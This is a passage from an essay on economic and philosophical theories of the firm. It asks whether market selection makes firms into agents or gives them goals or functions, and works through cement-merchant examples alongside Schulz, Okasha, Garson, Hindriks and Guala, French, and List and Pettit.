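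A firm with only a few rivals can gain an advantage over them by giving up some profit, if doing so reduces their profits more. Suppose that two merchants serve one town, each paying £8 a bag, and that the price starts at £20 and falls by £1 for every 10,000 bags they sell between them. If each sells 40,000, the price is £12 and each makes £160,000, which is the most that either can make given what the other sells. If one of them raises its sales to 60,000, the price falls to £10. Its own profit drops to £120,000, but its rival's drops to £80,000. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, calls this behaviour "spiteful". It lowers the firm's own chance of survival but lowers that of its profit-maximising rivals more, so where firms have market power the maximisers need not be the best survivors.

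### What the market selects in practice

Most data record a factory's revenue but not its prices. A concrete plant can therefore look productive because it wastes little, or because it has no competitor within thirty miles and charges high prices. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson separated efficiency from pricing in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008). They chose eleven products that differ little from one maker to the next, including ready-mixed concrete, cardboard boxes, bread and petrol. For these, the US manufacturing censuses from 1977 to 1997 gave physical quantities as well as sales. That let them measure how much each plant made from its inputs, what it charged, and how strong the demand for its output was at a given price.

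The more efficient plants tended to charge less. Efficiency and strong demand both made a plant less likely to close, and demand had the larger effect. New plants also charged less than established ones, so studies that measured efficiency by revenue had understated how efficient new plants were. Selection in these industries therefore acted on profitability, which depended only partly on efficiency. The evidence covers plants, and a firm can close a plant and stay in business.

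Even where selection operates, it may account for little of an industry's improvement. Average productivity can rise because plants get better, or because customers move to the better plants and the worse ones close. Only the second happened among the three merchants who never changed their rules. In *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (2001), Foster, Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan broke down the growth of US manufacturing productivity between 1977 and 1987. Improvement inside continuing plants accounted for about half of it, and the replacement of closing plants by new ones for about a quarter. The rest came from shifts in market share, chiefly towards plants that were themselves improving. In a 2006 article on retailing in the 1990s, they found that new shops replacing much less productive ones accounted for nearly all the growth. These figures are old and cover one country, but the two sectors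 differ too much for any single number to describe the strength of selection.

Selection among firms with fixed habits can't explain the half that came from inside the plants, because somebody changed how those plants worked. Firms that search for better methods, as Nelson and Winter's do, would make such changes, and so would a manager who wanted a bonus.

The surviving firms are not necessarily the most capable either. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which luck carries over from year to year and is occasionally extreme. Over time in the model, exceptional results come increasingly from luck, and selection can work against the most skilled firms. The review also reports Barnett's finding that large organisations are weak competitors, though their size protects them from failure.

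### Which end, if any?

The argument that firms have the goal of making profit because markets remove those that don't depends on conditions like Luo's, in which a firm must do everything it can just to break even. Those conditions include an endless stream of tiny rivals, which few cement merchants face. If merchants grow out of their own earnings and luck plays little part, selection favours reinvestment as much as return, and growth better describes their goal. If earnings are volatile and there is no rescue from bankruptcy, selection favours staying solvent, which means holding back money from the investors whose profit the firm is supposed to maximise. In a town with two merchants, selection may favour beating the other one.

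A single history can contain some of each, so it does not settle what a practice with that history is for. The clerks' rule of adding a quarter fits all of these ends equally well, but the ends call for different decisions when the company has a good year and £400,000 in the bank. On the figures above, a company that served its investors' profit would pay out £113,000 at once, and a company that served its own survival would keep most of it.

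## Does selection between firms make each firm an agent?

Whether a cement company aims at profit, growth or survival matters only if a company can have aims. One argument holds that market selection gives it that ability. A company prospers or fails as a whole, with its prices, lorries and debts, so markets select among companies rather than individual pricing rules. Natural selection acts on whole animals in much the same way, and biologists find it natural to regard an animal as an agent. The argument concludes that economists should regard a firm as an agent too.

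Schulz (2016) examines this argument in *Firms, agency, and evolution* by asking when markets select firms as collective units, and concludes that they do so only sometimes. He thinks other writers had already established, without drawing on biology, that firms could be agents.

The rival view is that a firm is only a bundle of routines, like the firms in Nelson and Winter's models. Schulz points out that Nelson and Winter treat people similarly, as embodiments of their skills. If that ruled out agency, he argues, an economy would contain no agents worth tracking.

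### What people copy and what goes bankrupt

The argument uses the philosopher of biology David Hull's distinction between replicators and interactors. A gene is a replicator because cells copy it. An animal is an interactor because it interacts as a whole with its environment, and how well it does determines which genes are copied into the next generation. In *The Firm as an Interactor*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) argue that habits and routines are replicators and that firms are interactors.

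A habit, in Hodgson and Knudsen's sense, is an acquired disposition to behave in a certain way, and it can go unused for years. It can't copy itself directly, as DNA can, but it can spread by imitation. If one clerk adds a quarter to the delivery cost and a new clerk imitates her, the new clerk eventually acquires the habit too. Hodgson and Knudsen check this against four conditions that Robert Aunger proposed. The original helps cause the copy, the copy resembles the original, the information that makes them alike comes from the original, and there are two where there was one. The resemblance is in what the clerks do, since their brains may be in quite different states. Because the new clerk imitates what she sees, she may also pick up things that were never part of the habit, such as rounding down for regular customers.

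The firm's role in selection is to succeed or fail as a whole. When the merchants who added a tenth closed their yards, nobody was left to teach the calculation to new clerks, so the rule disappeared.

Being an interactor in this sense requires very little. A merchant who can't pay the bank loses the yard, the lorries and the pricing rule together, and insolvency law would ensure this even if everyone in the company were working toward a different goal. Passengers on a ship likewise share its fate in a storm without forming an agent.

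Hodgson and Knudsen make a bolder claim in their 2010 book *Darwin's Conjecture*, in a passage that Schulz quotes: "Organizations as here defined have the capacity for goal-directed behavior". They say this holds whether or not an organisation has declared any goals, and that firms often have the cohesion needed to be interactors. Schulz finds the text unclear, but takes it to suggest that a firm that is an interactor is probably one because of the cohesion that lets it act collectively. If his reading is correct, the ability to act collectively comes first and explains why the market can select the firm as a unit. Selection would then be a sign that a firm is an agent, but would not have made it one.

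### Counting workers and counting yards

Biologists disagree about what it means for selection to act on a group. Suppose a region has two cement yards with ten loaders each. Careful loaders check every pallet, so they have less time to train apprentices. Apprentices work the way their teachers did. The north yard has eight careful loaders and the south yard has two. Builders prefer the north yard, so it has more work and takes on more apprentices. Each careful loader there trains three apprentices and each careless one trains four. In the south yard, each careful loader trains one and each careless one trains two.

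In both yards, a careless loader trains more apprentices than a careful one. But 26 of the 50 new apprentices (52%) are careful, compared with half of their teachers, because most of the careful loaders were in the busy yard. The apprentices then find jobs all over the region.

This is the kind of multi-level selection known as MLS1, in which a group's success is the number of offspring, or here apprentices, that its members have. In the other kind, MLS2, a group's success is the number of new groups it produces. Suppose the north yard opens three branches, each with loaders and habits like its own, and the south yard opens one. Three quarters of the new yards are then careful, however many apprentices either yard trained.

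The biologists John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler drew this distinction in 1988. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, they complained that failing to separate the different aims of such research had "generated needless controversy".

Schulz requires MLS2. In the story about apprentices, selection acts on loaders, and the yard is part of each loader's surroundings, much as good soil is part of a plant's. Schulz notes that biologists can often describe MLS1 as the selection of individuals whose success depends on the other members of their group. That description gives no reason to think of the yard as an agent. But he doesn't require a group's success to be independent of its members. If the north yard opens three branches entirely because its loaders are careful, the branches still count as the yard's offspring.

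### Offices that open offices

Schulz tests the argument with a computer simulation of a competitive market. Its firms consist of offices, where some workers are "expectation-exceeders" who do more than their jobs demand. Offices can found new offices, and offices with more exceeders do better. Schulz also includes a chance that a firm will fail to maintain the routines its exceeders support.

The market selected whole offices in some cases but not in others. Before a firm established itself, several others could survive alongside it for a long time. The share of exceeders among job applicants mainly affected how long a firm took to establish itself. The results held up when Schulz varied four of the settings together.

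Any such model needs new offices to resemble the offices that founded them, as a simpler calculation shows. Suppose half the offices in a trade are keen, meaning that most of their workers are exceeders, and the other half are ordinary. In each round, a keen office founds two new offices, an ordinary one founds one, and the old offices then close. If every new office takes after its parent, keen offices make up two thirds of the trade after one round and 97% after five. If new offices instead hire at random from the same pool of applicants, half of them will be keen whichever offices founded them, and the share will stay at a half. Competition likewise changed nothing among the merchants who drew their credit terms by lot.

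Most real cases probably lie between these two. Suppose keen offices found twice as many offices as ordinary ones do, but each office they found has a chance L of turning out ordinary, because the founding staff leave or the old habits don't survive the move. Suppose also that ordinary offices never produce keen ones. If p is the share of keen offices now, the next share is 2p(1 − L)/(1 + p), and it settles at 1 − 2L. If L is 10%, keen offices end up as 80% of all offices. At 30% they end up as 40%, and at 50% they die out. More generally, if keen offices found w times as many offices as ordinary ones, they last only if w(1 − L) is more than 1, so selection can't preserve even a large advantage if too few new offices inherit it.

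This gives the evolutionary argument a definite test. A chain that trains every new branch manager at an existing branch might pass, while a holding company that buys unrelated businesses and leaves them alone probably wouldn't.

Schulz acknowledges that his model primarily describes the selection of offices, with the selection of firms as a by-product. He thinks this changes nothing important, but if being selected as a unit is what makes something an agent, then the agent in his model is the office. The interests of an office and its firm can also conflict. Suppose one yard of the cement company opens a branch in a town where the company already has another yard. The branch earns £30,000 a year but takes £50,000 of profit from the existing yard. The yard that opened the branch has one more descendant, while the company is £20,000 a year worse off. If enough yards did this, the company would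 lose ground to its competitors, but such a company looks more like a group of rival agents than like one agent.

### Firms that grow and never reproduce

Some economists, including Jack Hirshleifer in 1977, doubted whether the comparison with biology could work, because firms grow, shrink and buy each other but rarely have offspring. Schulz mentions that philosophers have raised a similar worry about ecosystems.

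He replies that offices reproduce even when firms don't. A retailer that opens a branch in another town, with managers from an existing branch and the same manual, has produced something that resembles its parent and can produce branches in turn. Firms sometimes have offspring too, when employees leave to start a business and take the old firm's ways of working with them. Schulz cites the economist Steven Klepper's research on these spin-offs. A later model, in Strimling, Cordes and Su's *A Critical Human Group Size and Firm Size Distributions in Industries* (2019), combines spin-offs with growth and closures, and has firms run into a crisis when they reach a critical size.

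The reply answers the claim that reproduction is impossible in business, but it leaves out much of what economists mean by market selection. The merchant who gave builders six months to pay came to dominate the trade without opening a branch. Neither it nor its cash-only rival produced any new groups, so both score zero on that measure. On Schulz's criterion, then, a textbook case of market selection does not support the idea that the merchant was an agent.

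Treating growth as reproduction, with each extra £100,000 of capital counted as a new unit, doesn't rescue the case, because selection would then favour lumps of capital, and nobody thinks those are agents. Spin-offs are a separate problem because they can spread a firm's routines while harming the firm. A manager who leaves with the pricing rule and half the customers spreads the old firm's routines but may ruin it.

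### One purpose or several

The philosopher Samir Okasha thinks that whether it makes sense to speak of an agent at all depends on cases like this. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), he asks when biologists are justified in describing evolved things as if they had goals and strategies. A cactus has no mind, but a biologist may say that it grows spines to keep animals from eating it.

Okasha distinguishes two ways of thinking about evolution in terms of agents. Type 1 thinking treats the evolved thing, such as a cactus, as the agent. Type 2 thinking treats natural selection itself as the agent, as if it chose the best cactus. He considers type 1 often justified and type 2 a frequent source of confusion. Business reporters use type 2 language when they write that the market wants cheaper cement. This is harmless until someone reasons that because the market picks firms for their profits,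 the firms must be trying to make profits. A market has no chooser whose purpose a firm could take over. Okasha also argues that no theory guarantees that natural selection maximises fitness, which roughly means success in surviving and reproducing. Blume and Easley's models led to a similar conclusion about markets.

Type 1 thinking is appropriate only if the thing has what Okasha calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to one overall goal. For an organism, that goal is its own fitness. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives examples where this unity partly fails. Some male fruit flies carry genes on the X chromosome that destroy sperm carrying the Y chromosome. These flies produce far fewer working sperm, but the genes spread. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where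 a sheep may eat it. This helps the fluke, which needs to get inside a sheep, so not all of the ant's behaviour can be explained as serving the ant's own ends.

Such cases are exceptions because organisms have evolved ways to suppress conflict between their parts. Few groups have done so, and Okasha therefore accepts groups as agents only when they resemble a superorganism, a colony so integrated that it functions almost like one animal. Honeybee workers, for example, eat eggs that other workers have laid, which protects the queen's near-monopoly on reproduction.

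A firm also has ways to suppress conflict, such as audits, profit-sharing and dismissal. But its routines are less tied to it than genes are to a body. Genes mostly reach the next generation only if the body reproduces, so what helps the body reproduce usually helps them all spread. A routine can leave with any employee who changes jobs, and rivals can copy it. The cement company might have a pricing rule that lasted because yards that used it stayed open. It might also pay drivers a bonus per delivery, which sends lorries out half empty but lasted because drivers threatened to leave whenever anyone tried to end it. Each practice has an explanation, but they don't serve a common purpose. Hodgson and Knudsen's definition of an interactor requires the fate of a firm's routines to depend on how the firm fares, so a particular firm might fit it well or badly.

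In his review of the book, Robert Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees. If a single trait that evolved for some other reason were enough to destroy it, hardly any organism would qualify, and human beings count as agents despite a good deal of inner conflict. In his 2022 paper, Okasha requires only enough unity and allows minor deviations. This makes the condition more plausible but less decisive for firms, since nobody has said how much deviation is too much.

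Even a perfectly unified firm would meet only a condition for being described as if it had a goal. Okasha is explicit that the honeybee doesn't want anything. Saying that it wants the queen's young to do well states the function of its egg-eating, while its hormones explain why it eats eggs on a given day. He writes that a function belongs to a trait, whereas a goal belongs to the whole organism. Attributing a goal to an organism therefore implies that the functions of its traits fit together, but not that the organism represents the goal. By the same reasoning, if every routine in the cement company had survived because it helped the company open more yards, an economist could sensibly say that the company was trying to expand, even if nothing in the company represented expansion.

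### When the model of an agent fits

Schulz thinks that if economists can model firms as agents, this is evidence that the firms are agents, and that his model helps to specify when they are. He wants to show more than that economists can sometimes model firms this way, but he doesn't claim that his simulation proves that firms are sometimes agents.

Whether an agent model's success is good evidence that a firm has goals depends on how often such models would fit things that aren't agents. Suppose an agent model predicts well for 95 in 100 firms that really have goals, and for 80 in 100 firms that only follow inherited rules. An economist who thought a firm was equally likely to be either kind, and then found that the model fitted it, should raise her estimate that it has goals from 50% to about 54%. These figures are invented, but there are good reasons to think that the real rate for rule-following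 firms is high.

Portia spiders, which hunt other spiders, will take a long detour to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it. Okasha reports that experiments found no planning, although the spiders seem to survey the ground and plan a route. The spider reaches its prey by a simple rule, turning towards or away from horizontal lines in its field of vision. A biologist who modelled it as a planner would predict its path quite well but be wrong about how it finds that path.

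The keen offices in the calculation above are a clearer case, because nothing about them is hidden. The offices differ only in how many of their staff are exceeders and how many branches they found. None of them keeps a record of its branches or would act differently if it had too few. Even so, an economist who treated each keen office as if it wanted as many descendants as possible would correctly predict that keen offices take over, whenever new offices closely resembled their parents. The calculation therefore meets the condition for selecting whole groups, although no group in it pursues a goal.

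Agent models also succeed partly because they suit the way people think. The biologist Andy Gardner defends the language of agents against Okasha's doubts for this reason. According to Gardner (2019), logical problems that defeat most people become easy when restated in terms of agents with goals, so biologists who think this way are more likely to notice patterns and anticipate effects. This is a good reason to use agent models, but the benefit would be the same whether or not the firm was an agent. Okasha's own notion of as-if agency does not show that firms are agents either. *Concepts of agency in biology*, a summary of his 2023 paper, explains that treating an organism as if it were an agent leaves open whether it has the attributes of one.

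Schulz's conclusion is easier to accept if an economic agent is just a unit that economists need to track in its own right. A branch that passes its way of working to the branches it founds meets this definition, because economists who tracked only its individual workers would miss why that way of working was spreading. But under this definition, a branch can be an agent without having any goals.

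## Does being selected for profit give a firm a purpose?

A heart has no goals, but it is for pumping blood. Philosophers of biology explain such purposes without appealing to anyone's intentions, and their most influential account relies on selection. If the same account holds for firms, a market could give a firm's pricing rule a purpose that nobody at the firm has in mind. It would still be unclear whether the firm itself had that purpose.

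### What hearts and mark-ups are for

The heart circulates blood and makes a noise, but making a noise isn't one of its functions (*Functional explanation*, Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a way to tell functions from other effects. *The functions of institutions* (Hindriks and Guala, 2019) restates his proposal to say that a thing has a certain function if it is there because it does that job, and if the job gets done because the thing is there. Animals have hearts because hearts circulated their ancestors' blood, not because they made a noise.

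Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tied this idea more closely to natural selection. On their selected-effect theory, a trait's function is whatever natural selection favoured it for. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, gives three reasons for accepting the theory. The theory separates functions from lucky accidents, such as a nose's usefulness for holding up glasses. It also explains why a trait exists. If the function of zebras' stripes is to deter biting flies, as some biologists think, then the flies are the reason zebras have stripes. And it allows for malfunction, since a broken arm still has a function it can't perform.

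The clerks' rule of adding a quarter to the delivery cost does well on all three counts. It is still in use because it covered the costs of the yards that followed it, so its function is to earn a profit, and the easy arithmetic that appealed to the founder is an accidental benefit. If a discount warehouse opened nearby and the rule began to lose money, earning a profit would still be its function, just as pumping is still the function of a failing heart.

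A function therefore sets a standard that a thing can meet or miss. Garson calls functions "normative" only in this sense, not an ethical one. If gangs without a routine for collecting protection money broke up, the surviving gangs' routine has a function, and it fails by that standard in a week when nobody pays.

### What the standard leaves out

Suppose the warehouse opens and the clerks keep charging £10.00 for bags that cost £8.00. Sales halve to 50,000 bags, and the company loses £50,000 in a year. Anyone who knows the history of the rule can tell that it is failing and by how much, but the clerks can't, because they have no profit target to compare the loss with. The rule also gives them no choice of means, because it sets a single price for each cost. At £9.50, the company might have sold 90,000 bags and lost only £15,000.

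Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" in 1958 for the apparent purposefulness of living things, so that biologists could say that organisms pursue ends without suggesting that evolution follows a plan. Okasha reviews several accounts of this purposefulness. The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that a process is goal-directed if it has an endpoint and follows a program that encodes the endpoint. A stag's antlers can have a function but not a goal, because they aren't a process or an activity. Setting prices is an activity, so it could in principle have a goal.

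A company's manual is more literally a program than a genome is, since Okasha doubts that genes work as a fixed set of instructions. However, the philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that the knee reflex is also programmed and isn't directed at anything. The clerks' calculation is much like the reflex. They turn a cost into a price and stop when the sum is done, whether or not the company has made any money.

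Nagel preferred to look for outward signs, such as reaching the same end by different routes and returning to course after a disturbance. Okasha thinks such definitions have failed, partly because a salmon can be heading for its native stream even if the stream has dried up. He sees more promise in the idea that goal-directed processes arise partly from an inner state that represents the endpoint. In a simple case, the system compares that state with its actual condition and changes its condition to match. The representation needn't be conscious. If the processes people call goal-directed turned out not to share such a mechanism, Okasha would conclude that they have no real unity and that people are projecting goals onto them.

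A thing's function can also differ from its goal. Wright's example was plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial lights show that they move to keep the light around them constant, so he took this to be the behaviour's goal. He thought its function was to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha points out that the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but he accepts that a function can merely accompany the goal.

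A merchant could be in the same position as the plankton. Suppose a clerk checks a rival's price every morning and changes the merchant's own price to match. Both merchants buy from the same cement works at £8.00 a bag, so matching has always kept the price above cost, and merchants that didn't match have closed. The function of the practice is to keep the merchant profitable, but the clerk records the rival's price and corrects towards that. Then the rival finds a private supplier at £6.00 and cuts its price to £7.50. The merchant follows and loses 50p on every bag, before paying for its lorries. Selection for profit has left this merchant pursuing its rival's price rather than profit.

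Selection could also spread a goal of making profit. Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, suggest that stags want mates because stags that didn't compete for them left no offspring. This explains where the desire came from, but biologists may still need to mention a purpose to explain the stags' fights. Similarly, yards that hold a monthly meeting to compare profit with a written target might outlast yards that don't. The meeting would then have a function, and the target would represent an end. Market selection would explain why such meetings are common, but somebody would have had to set one up first. The company would have a goal because of what happens at the meeting, even if its yard had been the first to hold one.

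Some philosophers explain functions in terms of goals, rather than the reverse. Tugby's *Teleology* defends a goal-contribution theory, on which a thing has a function when it contributes to a goal of the system it belongs to, as the metal strip in a thermostat does by gauging temperature. On this theory, nobody can establish what the pricing rule is for without first knowing the company's goal. On the selected-effect theory, the rule's history reveals its function, but it doesn't follow that the company has a goal. So on neither theory can we infer from the history of a practice that the firm has a goal.

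### A firm with no past

If the cement company opened last Monday, its pricing rule has not yet helped it survive, so it is unclear how the rule could have a function under the selected-effect theory.

Under Millikan's definition, which Hindriks and Guala quote, something new can have a function either because it is a copy or because it was produced by something that already has a function. If a new merchant copies the quarter rule from a prosperous yard, the rule has the function of earning a profit from the first morning, because it exists as a result of what earlier copies did. If a chain of merchants has a pricing office that has lasted because its rules made money, and the office devises a rule that nobody has used before, that rule gets its function from the office's job.

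A rule can also acquire a function quickly through trial and error. Garson argues that when an animal tries several behaviours and keeps repeating the one that brought food, that behaviour has a function, even if it has no precedent in the evolution of the species. A new merchant might likewise try adding a fifth to its costs one month, a quarter the next and a third the month after, then keep whichever rule earned the most. That rule would have a function even though no firm had closed. But this merchant has to track its returns, which market selection never requires of a firm. So when selection takes place inside a firm, a rule's function is likely to come with something close to a goal.

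None of this covers a founder who invents an entirely new rule for a new company. One could say the rule is for whatever the founder meant it to do, as a chair is for sitting on, but that purpose comes from the founder's intentions. Garson presents his theory as an account of biological functions and doesn't count a failure to cover artefacts against it.

### Profit, growth or survival

Even a long history may not single out one function for the clerks' rule, because the rule fits profit, growth and survival equally well. The rule earns a profit, the profit pays for new branches, and more clerks learn the rule there, so every step helped to keep it in use. Okasha notes that which effect counts as "the" function depends partly on convention about how to divide up a chain of causes.

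Defenders of the theory can reply that a trait may have several functions, as Garson allows. This causes little difficulty for hearts, because pumping blood and keeping the animal alive rarely conflict, but a firm's rule can succeed by one standard and fail by another. Suppose the company makes its usual £50,000 in a year when its share of the region's trade falls from 20% to 15%. The rule has succeeded if its function is profit, but failed if its function is growth.

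More history helps only if it includes firms in which profit and growth diverged. If some merchants had reinvested their profits and others had paid them out, an economist could check whose practices spread. In a region where every profitable yard also grew, an economist could not use the record to distinguish selection for profit from selection for growth. Okasha suspects that picking out "the" goal along such a chain involves a similar convention. If a firm represents its own goal, there is at least further evidence to consult, because a budget that calls for a profit of £60,000 is different from a plan to open six branches.

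### Lasting without offspring

Millikan's account of direct functions depends on copying, but firms often succeed without being copied. The merchant that gave builders six months to pay won most of the business in its trade by growing, and it never opened a branch that could copy its credit terms.

Garson argues that there is no good reason to restrict functions to things that reproduce. His main example is the connections between nerve cells, which compete but don't have offspring. If an experimenter covers one of a kitten's eyes from birth, within months most of the neurons in its visual cortex respond only to the other eye. This doesn't happen if both eyes are covered, so it can't be due simply to disuse. The active connections seem to drive out the idle ones. Garson concludes that a connection which lasts because it carries visual information has the function of carrying it. On his theory,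 a trait's function is the activity that helped it reproduce or persist better than its alternatives within a population, so the merchant's credit terms can have a function even if they were never copied.

One objection is that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks hardness is their function. Garson replies that the rocks aren't a population, because how long one rock lasts makes no difference to the others. Neander then asked him about rocks in a pile, where the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson's answer uses a measure called linkage, which is the number of pairs that affect each other's chances of lasting, divided by the number of possible pairs. In a pyramid of ten rocks, 18 of the 45 pairs touch, so the linkage is 0.4. One could require linkage above 0.5 for a population, though Garson admits any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Or one could say the pile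 is a population only to a low degree.

Four merchants in one town, all competing for the same builders, have a linkage of 1. But cement is heavy, so merchants mostly compete with their nearest rivals. Suppose ten merchants are spread along a valley, and each competes only with its immediate neighbours. Then 9 of the 45 pairs affect each other, which gives a linkage of 0.2 and makes the cement trade less of a population than the rocks.

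Garson has a reply, because whole regions of the brain also have very low linkage, and he says the relevant population is the small group of connections competing for one target. For cement, that might be two neighbouring yards competing for the same builders, whose linkage is 1. But two touching rocks also have a linkage of 1, so linkage alone doesn't explain why a yard's pricing rule should have a function when a rock's hardness doesn't. Tim Lewens, whose work Garson discusses, thinks it is a waste of time to look for a principled line between genuine functions and cases like the rocks. Accepting this wouldn't undermine the explanation of why a pricing rule has lasted, but it would make the claim that a firm has a function much less impressive.

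Other theories of function don't require past competition. Frédéric Bouchard holds that the function of part of an ecosystem is its contribution to how well the ecosystem will persist compared with others. By that standard, the pricing rule of the company that opened last Monday could already have a function. Garson objects that a theory based only on future effects can't explain why a thing is there. Some other philosophers require a feedback loop but no competitors. For example, a pricing rule earns money, which pays the clerks who apply the rule. On this view, the pricing rule of a monopolist that has never had a rival would have a function.

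### Whether a benefit can explain a practice

Social scientists have long explained institutions by their benefits, and Jon Elster objected in 1983 that most of these explanations are incomplete. A benefit comes after the practice that produces it, so the explanation needs a feedback mechanism by which the benefit keeps the practice going. Natural selection provides one in biology, but Elster saw no general counterpart in society and thought social scientists should mainly explain what people do by their intentions. If a consultant claims that companies hold staff away-days because these build loyalty, Elster would ask how the loyalty causes the away-days to continue. The story about the quarter rule, if true, includes such a mechanism, because the profit kept open the yards where new clerks learned the rule.

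The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who read Marx's theory of history as a set of functional explanations, replied that one can have good evidence for such an explanation before knowing the mechanism. He took these explanations to claim that something exists because it tends to have a certain effect. If an economist looked at thirty regions and found that merchants add a quarter wherever this would be profitable, and a different amount wherever it wouldn't, that would be evidence that the profits explain the rule, even if she didn't know how. Elster's side can answer that some third factor may explain the match.

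Firms raise a further difficulty, which Friedman's as-if explanation shares. The match between firms' rules and profit would look the same whether bankruptcies had removed the unprofitable rules or owners had deliberately chosen the profitable ones. Cohen may be right that an economist can know that a practice exists because of its benefits without knowing the mechanism, but the economist would still need to know the mechanism to tell whether the practice has only a function or also serves somebody's goal.

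Pettit, one of the philosophers who credit some companies with intentions of their own, proposed in 1996 that the selection needn't have happened, and called this virtual selection. In *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (2000), he says the aim is to explain why a pattern is robust, not necessarily why it emerged or has lasted. Suppose that no merchant in the region has ever closed, and that all of them mark up their goods by a quarter because their parents did. A merchant who added only a tenth would lose £70,000 a year and soon have to change back or close. This threat explains why the custom would survive an experiment or a careless new manager, although no merchant has ever gone out of business.

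Virtual selection also applies to a company that opened last Monday, since it too would lose out in the market if it dropped the rule. But this depends on a claim about what would happen, and markets can take decades to remove an inferior practice. It also matters what would correct a bad rule. The owner of one yard might ignore the price unless the accounts showed a loss, and then step in at once. Another yard might have nobody watching, so that only insolvency would stop a bad rule. Only the first yard has a person's goal to guide a correction, yet both could charge the same prices for thirty years if neither made a loss.

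### The functions of institutions

Larue considers Hindriks and Guala's defence of a functionalist theory of why institutions exist and persist to be the clearest. In their theory, an institution is a set of rules that people follow because each does best by following them when the others do. Two drivers who keep meeting at a crossroads could each toss a coin to decide whether to give way, but they would sometimes crash. With a traffic light, neither gains by ignoring the signal, so the arrangement tends to last. Its benefits to the people involved help explain why it persists, so providing those benefits is its function. Hindriks and Guala admit that they know of no satisfactory general account of how institutions begin.

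This suggests a different history for the quarter rule, in which no yard closes. Builders have come to expect a quarter and pay it without haggling, while merchants who try another figure have to argue over it. The rule lasts because it saves everyone trouble, so its function is to settle prices quickly. The clerks would do the same sum, but it would not be for profit, and they could not tell which history had produced their rule.

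Hindriks and Guala distinguish this kind of function, which explains why an institution persists, from what they call its teleological function, the value it secures. If the mayor says the cement company is there to help house the town, she may be judging it by a standard she cares about without explaining why it is still open. The word "purpose" can mean either, so it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

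They also reject Seumas Miller's view that an institution's function is an end its participants share. Miller takes a university's end to be acquiring and spreading knowledge. But the professors may want prestige, the staff may simply want a job, and the president may care most about her own projects. The university may do little for knowledge and serve mainly to preserve existing social networks. It takes research to find out whether people hold the end that is supposed to define their institution, and whether that end has anything to do with the institution's survival.

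The cement company's stated purpose, the aims of its staff and owners, and the reason it has survived can differ in the same way. Its articles of association might commit it to supplying builders in the valley, while the clerks want their wages and the heirs want a quiet life. It might still be open only because its prices have covered its costs.

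## When do philosophers credit a company with beliefs and intentions?

Philosophers who think some companies have intentions look for them in how a company reaches its decisions. What the cement company's articles promise, what its staff want and why it has stayed open are not enough to show whether the company itself intends anything.

### How two votes become a company's decision

The philosopher Peter French made the best-known early case for corporate intentions in 1979. He argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure, which includes a chart of posts and reporting lines, along with rules for recognising the corporation's own decisions. A decision counts as the corporation's own if the right people made it in the right way and it carries out established policy. French claimed that this structure turns the acts and intentions of separate people into a corporate intention.

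Suppose the cement company has a policy of supplying builders throughout the valley, and any two of its three directors can commit it to buying land. Two of them vote to buy a field for a second yard. One thinks the builders there need a merchant, and the other wants to do a favour for the seller, his cousin. For French, the company bought the field intentionally, and its reason was to supply the builders, because the purchase carries out that policy. The second director's wish to do his cousin a favour explains his vote but isn't part of the company's reason.

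French's account makes sense of talk about a company's reason when its directors had different ones, but it may describe only a convention about what to call a decision. If a company's articles said that a coin toss settles land purchases, the toss would count as the company's decision. French also requires decisions to fit company policy, which rules out a toss that goes against it. But a company's policies could contradict one another, or ignore everything that happens in the valley, and its decisions would still meet his requirement.

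French mainly wanted to show that corporations can be morally responsible. Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, rejects French's and Pettit's arguments and concludes that the state should not prosecute corporations. He holds that even if some groups are moral agents, the corporation is not one. But moral responsibility takes more than beliefs and aims, since a fox has both and is not morally responsible. So even if Strudler is right, a company could still aim at profit.

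### A robot that stands bottles up

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit define an agent as something that represents its surroundings, has goals, and can act on the basis of those representations and goals. They apply the same definition to people, machines and firms.

*Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) illustrates agency with a simple robot. Its sensors scan a table for glasses, cups and bottles lying on their sides. When the robot detects one, it moves to it, grips it and stands it upright, adjusting for its size, shape and position. In odd lighting it may misjudge where a bottle is, and it may knock a glass off the table. Pettit still counts it as an agent, because in normal conditions it represents the table reliably and acts reliably on what it represents.

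A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but Pettit does not count it as an agent, because it copes with so little variation. The clerks who add a quarter to the delivery cost are closer to the sunflower, since their price depends only on that cost. The company whose heirs take no interest in it, and whose monthly meeting compares results with a profit target, is closer to the robot. Its accounts correspond to the robot's sensors, and its target corresponds to the upright bottle. To reach the target, the meeting can choose to change the price, drop a delivery round or look for a cheaper cement works.

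The robot example helps answer the sceptic's complaint that a profit target is just words the owner wrote. An engineer chose the robot's goal, but the robot will go on standing bottles up after she has died or changed her mind, so where a goal came from doesn't settle whose goal it is now.

A group agent needs a plan for making plans, so acting together once isn't enough. Pettit describes people on a beach who see a child in danger in the water and form a human chain to reach it. They have a common goal and a plan, but nothing in how they are organised determines what they would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. The cement company has a plan for making plans if its rules settle who must do what when the cement works closes, and it keeps that plan even if all its directors retire next year.

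List and Pettit also require a company to be somewhat rational. Its beliefs should match the facts, so its stock records should agree with the bags in the yard. Its beliefs should be consistent with one another, so it shouldn't budget the same £50,000 twice. And it should act on them, so its lorries should deliver what the sales desk has sold.

Unlike a robot's parts, a company's parts are people with aims of their own, so the sceptic can say that the company's beliefs are just its people's beliefs added up. List and Pettit reject this mainly because of the arithmetic of voting.

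### Three directors who all say no

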